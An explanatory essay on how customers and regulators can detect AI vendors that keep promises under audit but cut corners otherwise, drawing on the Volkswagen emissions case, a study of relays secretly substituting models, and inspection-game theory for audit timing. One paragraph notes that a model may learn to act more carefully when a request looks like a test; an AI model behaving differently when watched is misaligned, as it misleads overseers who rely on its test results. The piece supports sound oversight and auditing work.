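# Detecting AI vendors that behave well when observed and defect when unobserved

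## What it means for a vendor to behave differently when watched

A company that sells access to an AI model makes promises about which model will answer, how capable and safe that model is, and what each answer costs. The customer sees little beyond the answers and the bill, so the company can keep its promises when it believes somebody is checking and supply something cheaper or less safe the rest of the time. Detecting this takes some game theory, some statistics and a lot of inspection, and much of the useful experience comes from industries outside AI.

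The *vendor* is the company that supplies the model or service, whether it built the model or resells somebody else's. An *overseer* is a third party that checks the vendor, such as a regulator, an outside auditor, a public testing institute or a researcher. An *audit* is any deliberate check, from a single test question to an inspection of the vendor's premises. A vendor *defects* when it delivers less than it promised for its own gain, knowing that the other side would object. A server breakdown is not defection, even if it lets customers down.

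### The Volkswagen diesels

Volkswagen ran a scheme of this kind for most of a decade. Before it could sell a car in the United States, it had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the results of a laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. In that test, the car stands on rollers and follows a pattern of speeds that the EPA publishes. Volkswagen admitted, in the statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, that its supervisors had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet a strict new limit and attract enough American buyers. The company's engineers then wrote software to recognise the published pattern of speeds, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The car cleaned its exhaust properly on the rollers,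 but the software cut the cleaning back on the road.

The tests that exposed this were meant to compare American diesels with European ones, not to find fraud. European researchers had already measured diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit on the road, so the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a group at West Virginia University to test American diesels. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five Californian routes: a highway, three city centres and a mountain road. The group scanned each car for fault codes beforehand, repeated most routes, and swapped drivers between repeats so that one person's driving style would not affect the results. It also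 put two of the cars through the official test at a state laboratory and checked the portable equipment against the laboratory's own. Their nitrogen oxide readings differed by about a fifth, which is small compared with what the group found on the road.

The table gives their averages in grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

| Where measured | Car A | Car B | Car C |
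|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | no figure |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not driven |
| San Francisco | not driven | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Cars A and B easily passed in the laboratory, but on the road Car A emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and Car B roughly 5 to 20 times. The road tests were done with warm engines, which should have favoured the cars, since exhaust treatment works worst just after a cold start. Car C used the same type of treatment as Car B and stayed close to the limit everywhere except on the mountain, so the technology could evidently keep emissions near the limit in ordinary driving.

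Thompson and colleagues left the carmakers unnamed, cautioned that three cars could not support conclusions about diesels in general, and offered innocent reasons why Car B might do worse than Car C, such as an undersized catalyst. The university identified the two high emitters only later, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). In the more than 18 months between the study and that announcement, according to the Department of Justice, regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and its employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to mechanical problems.

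On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation that put the emissions at up to 40 times the standard and described how the switch worked. As quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the notice listed the switch's inputs as steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. These inputs can reveal a test because a car on rollers moves its wheels without being steered around corners. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2016.

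According to prosecutors, parts began to fail in some of the cars around 2012, and engineers suspected that the clean mode was wearing out the exhaust system because the cars spent too much time in it. In 2014 the company changed the software so that every car started in dirty mode and switched to clean mode only when it detected a test. The company told regulators and customers that the update improved durability and emissions.

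### The behaviour gap

The laboratory test was an *announced audit*, one the vendor knows about. The road study worked as a *covert audit*, one that passes for ordinary use, because the software could not tell a researcher on the highway from a commuter. The researchers measured a *behaviour gap*, the difference between how often a vendor keeps its promise in audited dealings and how often it does so in ordinary ones. A vendor that keeps its promise in 99% of audited dealings and 60% of ordinary ones has a gap of 39 percentage points.

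A gap of zero between watched and unwatched behavior does not prove honesty, since a vendor that cheats everybody, auditors included, also has no gap, though any competent audit can catch it. A gap does not prove defection either. Cars can pollute more on a mountain than on test rollers for reasons of physics. An English court considered this problem in litigation over roughly 1.6 million claims against other carmakers. The claimants argued that emissions should barely differ inside and outside the test, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026). Lady Justice Cockerill rejected that argument in July 2026. She held that the law on defeat devices (the term for such switches) covers only those with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of changing the emissions controls when they sense the test, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions*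 (2026). The claimants' lawyers call her reading much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe, and appeals are likely. The distinction is still sound outside the courtroom, because defection depends on what somebody knew and meant as well as on the measured gap.

A deliberate gap needs three things at once.

- *A gain from defecting.* Volkswagen gained a market that it believed it could not otherwise enter.
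- *Some recognition of audits*, meaning some ability to tell an audit from ordinary use. If audits fall at random and the vendor cannot spot them, it may still defect, but it will defect on audited and ordinary dealings alike and no gap will open.
- *An expected penalty smaller than the gain.* The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

An invented example shows how recognising audits weakens the deterrent effect of a penalty. Suppose a vendor saves $1 each time it defects, an overseer audits one dealing in a hundred, every audit of a defecting vendor catches it, and getting caught costs $1,000. A vendor that can't recognise audits expects to lose $10 for each $1 it saves, so it behaves. If it instead recognises 95% of audits and is honest on those, it saves about 99 cents per dealing and expects to lose 50 cents, so defecting pays.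 In general, if *a* is the share of dealings audited, *r* the share of audits recognised, *g* the gain and *F* the penalty, defecting pays when (1 − *ar*)*g* is greater than *a*(1 − *r*)*F*. With these figures, defecting pays once the vendor recognises more than about 90% of audits.

Whether penalties deter a vendor depends on how likely the vendor thinks it is to be caught. Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, civil penalties of $1.5 billion and, by the Department of Justice's estimate, about $11 billion in compensation and environmental repair. Penalties on that scale should deter any company that expects to pay them. The people involved presumably thought they never would, which was not unreasonable given that the test was published and their cars could switch behavior during it. The research that exposed them was inexpensive. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report in conference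 slides about the project that the research group's award was about $69,387.

### How this carries over to AI

Businesses mostly reach commercial AI models through an *API*, or application programming interface. The customer's program sends a request containing some text, the name of a model and settings such as how much randomness to allow. The vendor's computers send back an answer and a count of *tokens*, the word fragments that vendors usually charge by. The model runs on the vendor's machines, so the customer has to trust the vendor that the model named in the request is the one that answered. A customer who buys through a *relay*, a reseller that passes requests to models it does not own, has to trust the relay as well.

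A vendor could defect through an API by answering with a smaller model, running the right model in a cheaper and less accurate form, dropping a safety check, or overstating the token count. It could try to recognize tests from the account, the network address, the time of day, and whether the text looks like a test question. Volkswagen's software similarly used the steering wheel to recognize emissions tests.

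There is one complication that cars did not have. Volkswagen's software noticed tests because engineers wrote it to, so the switch and the company's decision were the same thing. An AI model may pick up in training a tendency to behave more carefully when a request looks like a test, although nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it. The vendor has not defected in that case. But its safety results now describe behaviour that customers will not get, and an overseer who relies on them goes as wrong as the EPA did. A covert audit can reveal either problem without showing which one it has found. The subject here is the company's choice, and models that notice tests matter chiefly because they make a vendor's test results mislead. (A vendor that learns of the tendency and goes on advertising the results has, of course, made a choice.)

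### What an audit can get wrong

Judging whether a few hundred answers came from the promised model is much harder than measuring nitrogen oxides in an emissions test. AI answers vary from one request to the next even when the vendor is honest, so an audit will sometimes be wrong. Its *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags an honest vendor, and its *power* is the probability that it flags a defecting one. Sending more test requests generally raises the power without raising the false-alarm rate, but it costs more and may make the audit easier to notice.

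Suppose an audit has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, and 100 of the 1,000 vendors it tests are defecting. It would flag 80 of the 100 defectors and 45 of the 900 honest vendors. So 45 of the 125 flags, or 36%, would be wrong, which surprises people who read "5%" as the chance that an accusation is mistaken. If only 10 of the 1,000 vendors were defecting, about 86% of the flags would be wrong.

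If defecting vendors can recognize an audit, they behave well during it, and the audit flags them at the same 5% rate as other vendors. Its power therefore drops from 80% to 5%, even though the test itself is unchanged.

Economists distinguish hidden action from hidden type. *Hidden action* is what the vendor does where the customer can't see it, such as which model answered a particular request. *Hidden type* is whether the vendor would keep its word unwatched or defect given the chance. Audits address hidden action, because they sample conduct. Customers judge a vendor's type by its reputation, the record it builds up over many dealings. A passed audit is also evidence about type, but only if defectors are more likely than honest vendors to fail it. Of the 875 vendors that pass the unrecognised audit above, 20 are defectors, so a customer who began by suspecting 10% of vendors should now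 suspect about 2% of those that passed. When the defectors recognise the audit, 950 vendors pass and 95 of them are defectors, which is still 10%, so the customer has learned nothing about type. Volkswagen's certificates were worthless as evidence for the same reason.

### Three terms from game theory

The vendor and the overseer each choose based on what they expect the other to do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

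Suppose a vendor gains $1 by defecting when it isn't audited, loses $9 by defecting when it is, and gains nothing by keeping its promise either way. An audit costs the overseer $1 and prevents $5 of harm if it catches a defection. If the overseer always audits, the vendor keeps its promise, and the overseer would save money by not auditing. If the overseer never audits, the vendor defects, and auditing becomes worthwhile. So no pair of fixed choices is stable. In equilibrium, both sides use *mixed strategies*, meaning that each acts at random with set probabilities. The overseer audits 10% of the time, which leaves the vendor indifferent between defecting and keeping its promise, because a 90% chance of gaining $1 offsets a 10% chance of losing $9. The vendor defects 20% of the time, which leaves the overseer indifferent between auditing and not auditing, because a 20% chance of preventing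 $5 of harm offsets the $1 cost.

A vendor that expects to go on selling also has future income to lose, though it will value that income at less than the same amount today, which is called *discounting*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. A customer who brings in $100 of profit every year from next year on is worth $900 today. If the vendor could make $500 now by cheating this customer, but would certainly lose the account, it does better financially by staying honest. A less patient vendor with a discount factor of 0.8 values the same account at $400 and does better by cheating. The more patient vendor also does better by cheating if it thinks the customer has only an even chance of finding out, since it then stands to lose $450 on average.

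## Turning the vendor's promises into claims that can be tested

The threat of losing a customer restrains a vendor only if the customer can tell when the vendor breaks a promise, and many promises about AI are too vague for that. No test result could contradict "access to the best models" or "enterprise-grade safety". Even a published safety policy can be disputed. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Testing the model couldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised.

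To test a reseller's claim that "you will get GPT-5", the customer has to specify which GPT-5 (OpenAI gives each release a dated name), for which requests, with which settings, and compared with what. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the claim in statistical form. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the promised model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the vendor's service does. An honest vendor keeps *Q* equal to *P* for every prompt the customer might send, whereas substituting another model makes them differ for at least some prompts.

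The claim is about probabilities because an honest vendor's answers also vary, so one odd answer proves little. It covers every prompt, so a vendor can pass on a list of well-known test questions and still be in breach everywhere else. In practice the claim needs some tolerance, because an honest vendor's hardware and default instructions shift the probabilities slightly.

To estimate *P*, the customer needs a *reference*, which is a trusted copy of the promised model or a trusted endpoint (an address where programs send requests to a model). If the developer has released the model for download, anyone with enough hardware can run a reference. For a proprietary model, the only reference is the developer's own service. So a customer can check a reseller of GPT-5 against OpenAI, but has no independent copy to check OpenAI against.

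### The ways to defect

| Defection | What the vendor gains | Does it show in the answers? | What evidence would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitution: another model answers every request | Most of the difference in running cost | Usually, if the two models differ enough | Comparison with a reference; the vendor's routing records |
| Partial substitution: another model answers some requests | The same saving on a share of requests, at less risk | Faintly, because genuine answers dilute the others | Many covert requests over time; routing records for each request |
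| Lower numerical precision | Less memory, often faster answers | Barely | Large comparisons with a reference; inspection of the running model |
| Less reasoning effort | Less computing per answer | On hard problems, seldom on easy ones | Scores on hard questions against a reference; response times |
| Inflated token counts | More revenue for the same work | No, only on the bill | A recount of the visible tokens; the vendor's records for hidden ones |
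| Unannounced updates | Freedom to change or cheapen the model without complaints | Over time, if the customer kept old answers | The same prompts repeated on a schedule; release records |
| Use of customer data against the contract | Free training material | Almost never | Data-access logs, training records, staff testimony |
| Neglected safety work | Saved staff time and an earlier launch | Only where a test happens to hit the gap | Dated test records, interviews, inspection |

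A vendor can lower a model's precision by storing each of its billions of numbers in fewer digits, so that the model takes up less memory. The result is still recognisably the same model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of full-precision models from those of reduced-precision copies, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

Reasoning effort and token counts are linked because many recent models work through a problem in text that the customer usually pays for but never sees in full. A vendor could therefore cut the reasoning short, or charge for reasoning that never happened.

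A vendor may also reroute requests because its servers are overloaded, which Cai and colleagues describe as potentially benign. But a vendor that hides the rerouting saves money on spare capacity at the customer's expense, and presumably knows that the customer would mind.

### The shadow-API study

Some of the best evidence on substitution comes from the least reputable part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examines "shadow APIs", which are relays that get around regional limits on proprietary models, sell access on their own credentials, and do not document where they send requests. Many of the researchers who relied on these relays work in China, where OpenAI does not offer its API.

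To find the relays, the group began with papers that two AI conferences accepted in 2024. Of these, 2,113 had published code, and 92 of the projects used language models through an API. Twenty-one of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The group then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, collected any new shadow addresses, and repeated the search until it found no more. It found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the group wrote up its results.

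The group tested three of the 17 services, choosing these three because they were popular, open to the public and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It tested eight models at each service, or 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025. It did not contact the services, because warning them might have changed what they supplied.

To identify the model behind each endpoint, the group used LLMmap, which sends a set of probing questions and measures how far the answers are from those of known models. It then reports the nearest of the 60 models in the group's database. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the nearest model was not the one advertised. Five of these endpoints were at one service, four at another and two at the third. Three more endpoints matched the right model, but their answers were over 1.25 times as far from it as the official service's answers were.

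Tool error is unlikely to explain that many failures. The group tested LLMmap on six of its own endpoints, three of which secretly ran a substitute model, and found a false-alarm rate of 3% and a power of 95%. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. The test was somewhat easier than the real market, since every substitute was a model the group already suspected.

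It is much less clear what the failing services were running instead. In four of the 11 failures, the nearest match was a larger or more expensive model than the one being sold. The supposed GPT-4o-mini was closest to GPT-4o, the supposed GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, and the supposed Gemini-2.0-flash, at two services, to the more expensive Gemini-2.5-flash. A relay that pays list prices would lose money on these substitutions.

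The tool matched the model that two services sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can track the promised model on standard tests, but a similar-sized model that they ran on the same test scored 3%, against 14% for GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than GPT-5. It seems more likely that the services were running a model missing from the tool's database, and that the tool picked the closest entry. A separate statistical test found that the services' answers differed from the official ones, so customers were probably not getting an unaltered GPT-5.

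A correct match did not guarantee good performance either. The tool identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through those services and 84% through Google's own endpoint. The group guesses that the services had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns among the mismatches:

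- *Information premium.* One service charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash and apparently served Gemini-2.5-flash. The customer may have got a newer model, but paid more than the official price of either.
- *Discount substitution.* The same service charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5 while the answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B. Despite the name, the customer got no discount.
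- *Resale markup.* Another service charged 9% above the official price for GPT-4o-mini, and its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model.

Price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost across the 24 endpoints, but that sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship.

The group cautions that a match with another model supports a charge of substitution but does not prove it or show intent. One of the three services drew on more than 54 upstream suppliers, so it may have been cheated itself. In that case the service has not defected, although its customers are no better off. A close enough imitation of the promised model would pass both tests, and a service that passes can later change suppliers. The findings cover only the three services tested, not the other 14 or large cloud companies.

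### When the vendor says that it switches models

A vendor can serve a different model from the one requested without defecting. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automated checks screen every request to Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Most flagged requests can go to a less capable model, currently Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and chemistry. The customer sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. Customers can turn switching off, and flagged requests then stop. At launch, Anthropic put the average share of sessions affected at under 5%.

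API customers must opt in to the switching. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that each response then names the model that produced it and lists every attempt with its token count, which lets the customer check the bill. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, but customers can specify their own fallback models instead.

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, sending riskier cybersecurity requests to the older GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the switch appears in the API request logs. OpenAI had not yet added notices to some of its products, so for a while some users could have had requests rerouted without being told on screen.

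Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that is harder to classify. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the safeguard deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without showing users when this happened. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the 319-page safety document published with the model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

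Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). That may well be true, but a customer whose innocent request was caught would have paid for a worse answer and had no way of knowing.

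Anthropic disclosed the policy, which is a large difference from Volkswagen, but not the individual cases. Customers can plan around a switch only if they know in advance that it may happen and can see when it does. Testing would have been a poor way to discover this switch. At 0.03% of traffic, an auditor would have needed to sample about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would still have had to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been.

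### A customer worth $600,000

Suppose a customer pays a vendor $100,000 a month for a named model. Running the model costs the vendor $50,000, and the rest is profit. The vendor has a substitute that costs 80% less to run. This gap is plausible, since OpenAI's list price for GPT-5-mini was 80% below its price for GPT-5 in December 2025, although list prices are only a rough guide to running costs.

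The vendor would save $40,000 a month by using the substitute for every request, or $4,000 by using it for 10% of them. The customer would pay $10,000 a month for that 10%, which would cost $2,000 if the substitute were priced in proportion to its running cost.

If the customer finds out, it leaves, and the vendor loses twelve months' profit, or $600,000. The 10% substitution would take 150 months to save that much. The estimate doesn't account for discounting, legal damages or any other customers who leave when they hear about it. It also assumes that the customer would otherwise have stayed for a year, which may be too long for a customer who was already considering other vendors.

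### Contract terms that make audits possible

Customers should not rely on general consumer law to fill gaps in an AI contract. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) reports second-hand that lawyers usually treat AI models as services rather than goods, so warranty law for goods fits them badly.

The contract should name a fixed, dated version of the model, state its numerical precision and default reasoning effort, and list any other models that may answer and when. Customers will struggle to detect a small drop in precision from outside, but the clause makes the drop a breach, which an inspector or a former employee may reveal. The contract should also include dated copies of promises the vendor makes elsewhere, because vendors revise their documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, for instance, had a changelog two days after release noting that a previous version had described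 the initial safeguards on AI development.

Vendors have good reasons to update models, so the contract should require them to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for the customer to compare the two. Otherwise a vendor can explain away any suspicious change in the answers as an improvement.

Both sides should keep logs. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers save the raw answers along with the endpoint's address, the model name, the response time, the token counts and, where the service supplies them, the probabilities of individual tokens. Some of this is easy to automate. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model produced each answer when Anthropic's service switches models, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. The vendor should keep its routing records for an agreed period. A dishonest vendor can still put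 a false model name on a response, but a false name on a specific, dated request is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding than a vague line in a brochure.

Finally, the customer needs the right to test without notice, from accounts that the vendor cannot trace to it, and the right to publish what it finds. Both rights matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that buying from shadow APIs may have violated the official providers' terms. They also masked most of the letters in the names of the 17 services, and plan to release the full evidence only under controlled access. That is understandable, but many customers of the worst service cannot easily learn that they are using it, so the service keeps their business.

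## How often to audit, and when

A customer whose contract allows testing without notice still has to decide how often to test. Audits cost money, but a vendor that thinks they are rare may risk defecting. Economists study this problem as an *inspection game*. The simplest version has two players and needs only a little algebra.

### The inspection game

Each month the vendor either keeps its promise or defects, and the overseer either audits or does nothing. The overseer can also be a customer who does its own checking. Defecting saves the vendor *k*. An audit costs the overseer *c* and catches a defecting vendor with probability *d*, the audit's power. A vendor that is caught loses *F*. The overseer gains *B* from catching a defection instead of missing it.

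The table gives the average payoffs, ignoring false alarms for now. The overseer's payoffs include only what an audit changes, so they leave out the harm from undetected defections.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor keeps its promise | Vendor 0, overseer −*c* | Vendor 0, overseer 0 |
| Vendor defects | Vendor *k* − *dF*, overseer *dB* − *c* | Vendor *k*, overseer 0 |

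If *dF* is greater than *k* and *dB* is greater than *c*, no pair of fixed choices is stable, as in the example from the first section, so the game has only a mixed equilibrium (von Stengel 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

If the overseer audits with probability *p*, a vendor that defects saves *k* and expects to lose *pdF*. These are equal when *p* = *k*/(*dF*). At any higher audit rate the vendor does better by keeping its promise.

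If the vendor defects with probability *q*, an audit costs *c* and brings in *qdB* on average. The overseer breaks even on an audit when *q* = *c*/(*dB*) and does better by auditing at any higher defection rate.

The earlier example, with its 10% audit rate and 20% defection rate, is a special case in which *k* is $1, *F* is $10, *c* is $1, *B* is $5 and audits always detect defection.

If *c* is greater than *dB*, auditing is never worth its cost, so the overseer never audits and the vendor always defects. Small customers can easily be in this position. A customer who loses $50 a month to a cheap substitute will not spend $500 to find out, and the vendor can predict this.

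### Why a larger penalty may not help

The penalty *F* appears only in the formula for the audit rate. If a legislature raises *F* tenfold, the overseer audits a tenth as often and the vendor defects as often as before.

A harsher penalty doesn't lower the defection rate in the long run, because the overseer responds to it too. The vendor behaves for a while, and audits stop finding anything. The overseer then cuts back on audits to save money, until they are so rare that the vendor gains from defecting again. The defection rate settles at the point where auditing is just worth its cost, which depends on the overseer's costs and gains. Lowering that rate requires audits that are cheaper or more likely to catch defection, or a larger reward to the overseer for catching a defector.

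Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) get the same result in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, which models one AI system that answers questions and another that decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, harsher punishment for bad answers lowers the rate of checking, while the rate of bad answers depends only on the checker's payoffs. The checker is also penalized whenever it checks a good answer. In the notation above, if auditing an honest vendor lowers the overseer's payoff by an extra *f* through disputes and lost goodwill, the defection rate rises to (*c* + *f*)/(*dB* + *f*).

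Agarwal and colleagues add that two players who adjust gradually will not generally settle at the equilibrium. The same seems plausible for regulators and companies. Audits would probably surge after a scandal and companies would behave well, but audit budgets would then shrink and another scandal would follow.

The claim that penalties don't reduce defection assumes that the overseer gains nothing from a larger penalty. If part of the money goes to whoever catches the vendor, as damages go to a customer who sues, *B* rises along with *F* and defection falls. The claim also assumes that the overseer keeps recalculating whether the next audit is worthwhile, which is a lot to expect of a government department.

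### Committing to an audit rate

The vendor defects some of the time because the overseer can always decide to skip an audit. If the overseer instead commits to an audit rate slightly above *k*/(*dF*) and the vendor knows this, defecting loses money on average in every month, so the vendor stops. The literature calls this *inspector leadership*. In von Stengel's version, the inspector uses the same random schedule as in the equilibrium without commitment, but the other side behaves as long as any inspections remain.

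The audit rate can be low. The customer in the previous section had an account worth $600,000 to the vendor over a year, and the vendor could save $4,000 a month by sending 10% of the requests to a cheaper model. Assume an audit catches this with probability 0.69, which depends on the number of test prompts and is discussed later with the tests. The customer then needs an audit rate of 4,000/(0.69 × 600,000), or about 1% a month, which averages one audit every eight or nine years.

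The audit rate must also deter other ways the vendor could profit from cheating. Replacing the model on every request saves the vendor $40,000 a month. Deterring that would require audits in 6.7% of months if each audit were perfect, and in 9.7% of months if the audit's power were only 0.69.

Lock-in greatly raises the required audit rate. A customer who has built a product around one vendor's model may stay even after catching the vendor cheating. If only one caught vendor in ten loses the customer, the average loss to a caught vendor falls to $60,000. The required rate then rises to about 10% a month for the 10% substitution and to between 67% and 97% for full substitution. At the rates needed for full substitution, the customer is auditing nearly every month and would do better to make it easier to switch vendors.

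The required audit rate also rises if the vendor can recognize audits. If it spots nine in ten and behaves during those, deterring the 10% substitution takes an audit rate of about 9% without lock-in and about 52% with it.

The value of commitment shows up in the customer's costs. Suppose that an audit costs $500, and that catching the 10% substitution recovers the $8,000 a month that the customer was overpaying. Without commitment, the vendor defects in 500/(0.69 × 8,000), or 9%, of months, which costs the customer about $725 a month on average. With commitment to a 1% rate, the customer pays $5 a month for audits and gets what it paid for. (If each audit of an honest vendor also costs $200 in friction, the defection rate without commitment is about 12%.)

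### Keeping the commitment

When a commitment to audit works, the vendor behaves and every audit comes back clean, so the audits look pointless and someone will propose cutting them to save money. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) opens with the American aviation regulator, which from the early 2000s increasingly let manufacturers certify their own planes to save costs. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two of its 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed "grossly insufficient oversight".

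Achim and Knoepfle ask what a regulator can do if it can't commit to inspections in advance. In their model, a company works to stay compliant but sometimes fails despite its best efforts, and it reports its own status to the regulator. The regulator can check a report only by paying for an inspection. In the best arrangement they find, inspections happen at fully predictable times. The regulator inspects on schedule even though it expects to find nothing, because if it missed a date, the company would conclude that nobody is watching and stop making an effort.

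Random inspections do not help a regulator that cannot commit to carrying them out. If it skips one, the company cannot tell whether the regulator shirked or no inspection was due, so the regulator has no reason to resist skipping. If the regulator can commit, random inspections are cheaper than predictable ones.

In the model, the company can also report its own breach. The regulator then fines it and suspends inspections until it reports that it is complying again. The fine is smaller for an early report, to discourage the company from waiting in the hope of fixing the problem before the next inspection.

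Predictable inspections work in this model only because compliance persists, so a company that has neglected its duties cannot fix everything the night before. As persistence shrinks, the cost of enforcing compliance this way grows without limit. AI vendors' promises differ in how long compliance persists. Training a safety team, keeping proper test records and separating customer data from training data all take months, so an inspector who arrives on a known date can still find evidence of neglect. But a vendor can change which model answers from one request to the next, so if it knows the date of a routing audit, it can serve the promised model that day and a cheaper one the day after.

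Audits for model substitution have to be random, and the overseer has to find a way to commit to keeping them random. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, and selecting inspections by a sampling method whose public records anyone can verify. An overseer might draw the year's audit dates at random in January, leave a sealed list of them with a third party, and publish the list the following January so that anyone could check that the audits took place.

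Infrequent audits are easier to verify when one overseer watches many vendors. A customer that audits once in eight years is hard to tell apart from one that never audits. An overseer that audits 1% of its 200 vendors each month can promise exactly two audits a month, and its published totals would show if it skipped a month.

Many overseers have a fixed number of audits and must decide when to use them. Von Stengel works out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, with the theft of nuclear material as one example. He assumes that the inspected party sees each inspection and can count how many are left.

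Suppose an overseer has one audit to use in twelve months, and the vendor is looking for a single chance to defect and would lose as much if caught as it would gain if not. The overseer should audit with probability 1/13 in the first month. If it has not yet used the audit, it should audit with probability 1/12 in the second month, 1/11 in the third, and so on, and with certainty in the last month. The audit then has a 1/13 chance of falling in each of the first eleven months and a 2/13 chance of falling in the last.

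When the penalty is larger, the overseer should hold the audit back. In the running example, a vendor that the customer catches ends up losing 149 times what it would have gained. At that ratio, the overseer should save the audit for the last month 93% of the time, according to von Stengel's formula. The unused audit deters the vendor, because once the vendor has seen it, the vendor can defect safely for the rest of the year. A vendor that can't detect audits can't tell how many have been used, which is another reason to keep them covert.

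### Fixed dates or random ones

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, assume that the regulator can commit to an inspection schedule and ask which one it should choose. In their model, a company sells a product whose quality switches between high and low over time. The company's hidden effort makes high quality more likely. There are no fines, so the company works only to protect its reputation, which depends on published inspection results.

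In this model, inspections motivate the company to make an effort and give the regulator information it can use, for instance to steer customers towards better suppliers. Random inspections are best when the main concern is effort, and inspections at fixed dates are best when it is information.

Random inspections can save money because fewer are needed to keep a company making an effort. The company benefits from effort today only if the resulting quality lasts until the next inspection, so it discounts a distant inspection heavily. Suppose, as an invented example, that quality can change about once a year, that the company discounts money at 10% a year, and that it makes an effort only if the next inspection, after both discounts, counts for at least half as much as an immediate one. By the formulas of Varas and colleagues, fixed inspections must then come at least every 7.6 months. Random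 ones, equally likely on any day, can be 10.9 months apart on average, which means about 30% fewer inspections.

A fixed inspection schedule is wasteful because the company is most tempted to defect the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator has to make the interval short enough to deter defection on that day, which makes it shorter than necessary for all the others.

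By contrast, a regulator that inspects to gain information learns little from an inspection soon after the last one, because quality has probably not changed. When both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues find that the regulator should leave a company alone for a set time after each inspection. It should then inspect some of the companies and move the rest into a pool, from which it picks at random regardless of how long each has been there. The length of the wait can depend on the last result.

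If the main concern is that a vendor will secretly swap models, a quiet period after an audit is a bad idea because the vendor can make the swap then. A quiet period makes more sense after a full review of safety practices, which takes weeks and is unlikely to find much new if repeated a month later.

The best timing also depends on what the company is supposed to achieve. Achim and Knoepfle cite a result, again for an overseer that can commit, that random inspections give the best incentives when the job is to avoid a breakdown, and fixed dates do when the job is to reach a breakthrough. Slacking on maintenance makes an early disaster more likely, so a company that slacks may not expect to last until a late inspection and fears it less. Random timing helps because the inspection might come early. Slacking on research makes the project last longer, so the company is more likely to still be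 working on it when a scheduled inspection arrives, and a fixed date is an effective threat that takes little effort. Keeping a deployed model safe looks like maintenance, which favors random audits. Building a promised new safeguard is closer to research, so a customer can reasonably schedule the review.

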